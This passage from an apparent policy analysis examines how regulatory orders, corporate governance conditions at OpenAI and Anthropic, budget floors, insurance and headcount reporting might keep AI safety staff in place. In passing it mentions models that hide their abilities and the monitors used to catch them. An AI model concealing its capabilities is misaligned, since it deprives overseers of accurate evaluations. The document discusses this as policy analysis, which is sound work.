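The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook came with a $5 billion penalty and was to last 20 years. It required an independent privacy committee on the board, and compliance officers whom only that committee could remove. This protected the officers from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who controlled most of the company's votes. He and the officers had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme met the order, and could face criminal penalties for lying. An outside assessor approved by the FTC would check the programme every two years.

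The order didn't freeze the number of people doing the work, and the compliance officers' protection didn't extend to their staff. In October 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, dismissed staff in the risk organisation that reviewed new products for privacy problems. The company said it needed fewer people because it was replacing many manual reviews with automated ones. The order requires reviews and documentation, so Meta could argue that software satisfied it.

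Twitter agreed to its FTC order in May 2022, five months before Elon Musk bought the company. The FTC had accused it of targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for account security. Twitter had to pay $150 million, run a privacy and security programme, put qualified employees in charge of it, review new products for privacy risks and submit to outside assessments. It did not have to set up a board committee like Facebook's to protect those employees.

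The order did not keep senior staff in their jobs. About two weeks after the takeover, chief information security officer Lea Kissner, chief privacy officer Damien Kieran and chief compliance officer Marianne Fogarty resigned. A company lawyer warned colleagues in an internal message that engineers would have to certify for themselves that their work complied with the order. The FTC said it was watching with "deep concern".

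European law had a similar effect. Kieran had also been Twitter's data protection officer, and Ireland's regulator confirmed that the company named an acting replacement within days. The GDPR ensured that somebody held the title, but its rule against dismissal couldn't keep an experienced officer who wanted to leave.

The order hadn't prevented the job losses, but it did affect what the remaining staff did. In December 2022 Musk told employees to give outside writers full access to the company's systems. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, later told Congress that veteran security employees had limited the access, which prevented a likely violation. The order gave them a legal reason to refuse the owner's instruction and protect users' data.

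The order also survived a court challenge in 2023, when X asked a federal court to lift or change it and to excuse Musk from testifying. A judge refused that November, so the company remained bound by the order under its new owner. A change of government is a more serious threat to the order, because only the government enforces it. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and an agency that sympathises with a company can leave its order in place but stop checking whether the company complies.

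For AI safety teams, Facebook's version is the better model because it specified who could remove the officers and made executives personally answerable. But a regulator usually has to find a violation before imposing such terms. California's suit against OpenAI could lead to similar terms if the state wins or the case settles.

### OpenAI's conditions and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change but agreed not to in return for concessions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20.

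The concession the group considers most important requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions on safety and security. This gives them a legal justification for heavy safety spending, the cost of which directors of an ordinary company may have to explain to investors.

Other conditions determine who has power over the company. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has the exclusive right to appoint and remove the company's directors (Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards and halt the release of a model. Within a year, the foundation's board had to have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair (Delaware Department of Justice's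 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). The rest may sit on both boards, so most of the people supervising the company could also be running it.

Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics found many gaps in the deal, and that OpenAI didn't answer questions about how it would keep the foundation independent. The foundation's stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion at the time. The stake could fund a lot of safety research, but it also makes the foundation richer when the company's products sell.

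The attorneys general can enforce the conditions, and both reserved the right to go to court. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes twice-yearly meetings with the foundation's directors, quarterly meetings with senior company staff, and 21 days' notice before any restriction of the foundation's powers. California's side of the deal, the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is a signed contract between the state and the nonprofit. OpenAI also pledged to remain in California, which makes it harder for the company to escape the state's supervision.

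Federal deregulation wouldn't obviously cancel these conditions, since they rest on state law about charities and companies rather than on an AI statute. But both states elect their attorneys general, and a successor could hold the meetings without threatening to sue. Safety staff have no clear right to enforce the deal.

The conditions also let the company decide how large its safety teams are and how they are organised. OpenAI merged those teams into research nine months after signing. A committee that can stop a release still relies on staff to find reasons to do so. If the company let the evaluation team shrink, the committee might see fewer alarming results and have less cause to intervene.

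#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors own no shares in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would come to elect a majority of the board. The arrangement was meant to keep directors from losing their seats for putting safety ahead of profit.

The trust has some direct influence on safety decisions. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company may justify releasing a model partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If Anthropic makes this argument, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report, according to Williams and Freund. This lets outsiders object to the argument a company would most like to use when its competitors are less careful about safety.

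However, the trust did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment. The trustees may have agreed with the change, which many safety researchers defended, so this doesn't show they were powerless. According to the 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Amazon and Google, the biggest early investors, held no voting shares, but Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could bring in owners who never chose this arrangement.

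Regulators and employees normally cannot force the trustees to act. The trust is therefore less vulnerable than OpenAI's conditions to a change of government, but more vulnerable to shareholders. Both influence who makes decisions about safety staff, but neither guarantees those staff their jobs.

### Budget floors, reserve funds, insurance and headcount reports

A company could also commit money or staff directly. Most versions of this idea exist only in other industries or as proposals.

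| Device | Where it exists | Proposals for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum budget, staff or computing power | OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power, without an auditor | Bengio, Hinton and others; Williams and Freund |
| Money set aside in advance | Decommissioning funds for American nuclear reactors | No developed plan for safety salaries |
| Insurance terms | Cyber insurance; early policies for AI agents | Insurers that audit AI products |
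| Mandatory headcount reports | Content moderators under the DSA | None in SB 53 or the RAISE Act |

The largest proposed minimum came in 2024, when researchers led by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Williams and Freund suggested a more modest minimum for Anthropic's safety roadmap. They think that minimum would cost relatively little and make the company noticeably more accountable.

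OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to safety work, but nobody outside the company could check whether it kept the promise. An auditable pledge would define the total that the percentage applies to, set a minimum for each quarter, name an auditor with access to the usage records, and say what happens if the company falls short. If a contract with a large customer included these terms, the customer could cancel or sue over a breach without waiting for a regulator.

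Setting money aside in advance removes much of the reason to cut a safety team. Owners of American nuclear reactors must show they can pay to dismantle them, usually by building up a trust fund they can't spend on anything else. If an AI company put two years of a team's salaries ($20 million in the earlier example) into a similar fund, closing the team would save the company nothing during those two years, as the last row of the table of withdrawal penalties shows. A new owner couldn't take the money back, but it could make the team's work so frustrating that people left. The protection would also end when the fund ran out.

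Insurers already influence security work. Companies that want insurance against cyberattacks often have to show that they use protections such as two-step login, and those with weak defences pay more or get no policy. In 2025 the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began offering audits and insurance for AI agents on a similar model. A change of government doesn't lead insurers to change their terms, as long as courts still award damages. But insurers cap what they pay and avoid risks they can't price, so they will probably care more about a chatbot that wrongly gives refunds than one that helps someone make a biological weapon. They also tend to ask whether a control works rather than how many people run it.

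Reporting headcount is the least burdensome measure. The moderator counts required by the DSA let outsiders see the cuts at X and TikTok, though they didn't prevent them. Neither American law requires anything similar for AI safety staff. New York might be able to get these numbers without new legislation, since a developer's disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Officials could try asking for the number of people who evaluate dangerous capabilities, although developers might argue that the quoted phrase covers only details like the ownership and contact information the act lists next.

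### The case against fixed staffing floors

Twitter's figures are a good argument against setting minimum safety staffing as a share of all staff. Safety engineers kept their share of the workforce after the takeover, so the company would have met such a minimum while dismissing four in five of them. A fixed number avoids this problem but doesn't adjust as the company grows. A minimum of 40 people that suits a company of 1,000 is too low once it has 5,000.

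Companies could also meet a minimum for safety staffing by changing job titles. A 3% minimum would require 150 safety staff at a company of 5,000. If 100 employees already work on safety, the company could give 50 engineers who keep its servers running the title "AI reliability and safety" without doing any more safety testing. Auditors could check what these people do, but many tasks are hard to classify. In one afternoon, the same researcher may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is safety work, and to follow instructions, which improves the product.

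Companies could also meet a staffing minimum by hiring the wrong people. Under pressure to reach a number, they will hire whoever they can find fastest, and far more people can complete a risk template than can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. The minimum could then favour documentation over safety work, as Keller says the DSA does, and managers who employed more people than it required might start to treat it as the target.

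Automation makes headcount a worse measure of safety every year. OpenAI's new monitoring can raise an alarm during training faster than any number of human reviewers could. A company that replaced 30 people with such a system might become safer or less safe, but it could break a staffing rule either way. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A minimum for computing power would reward a company for running a poor monitor on more chips.

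Supporters of staffing floors can reply that a crude minimum is harder to argue away than a duty to be careful. A company that relabels staff to meet the floor has to make a false statement to an auditor, which SB 53 might treat as misleading if the floor were part of the company's framework. A floor also limits gradual staff losses from attrition, because the company has to start replacing people who leave once it reaches the minimum.

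A less rigid rule would treat cuts to safety resources the way SB 53 treats changes to safety frameworks. A developer whose safety staff or safety computing fell by more than, say, a fifth in a quarter would have 30 days to publish the figures and explain the drop. The company could still automate work or shrink a team that had finished its project. Because the company would write the explanation itself, officials would need the power to inspect the records behind it.
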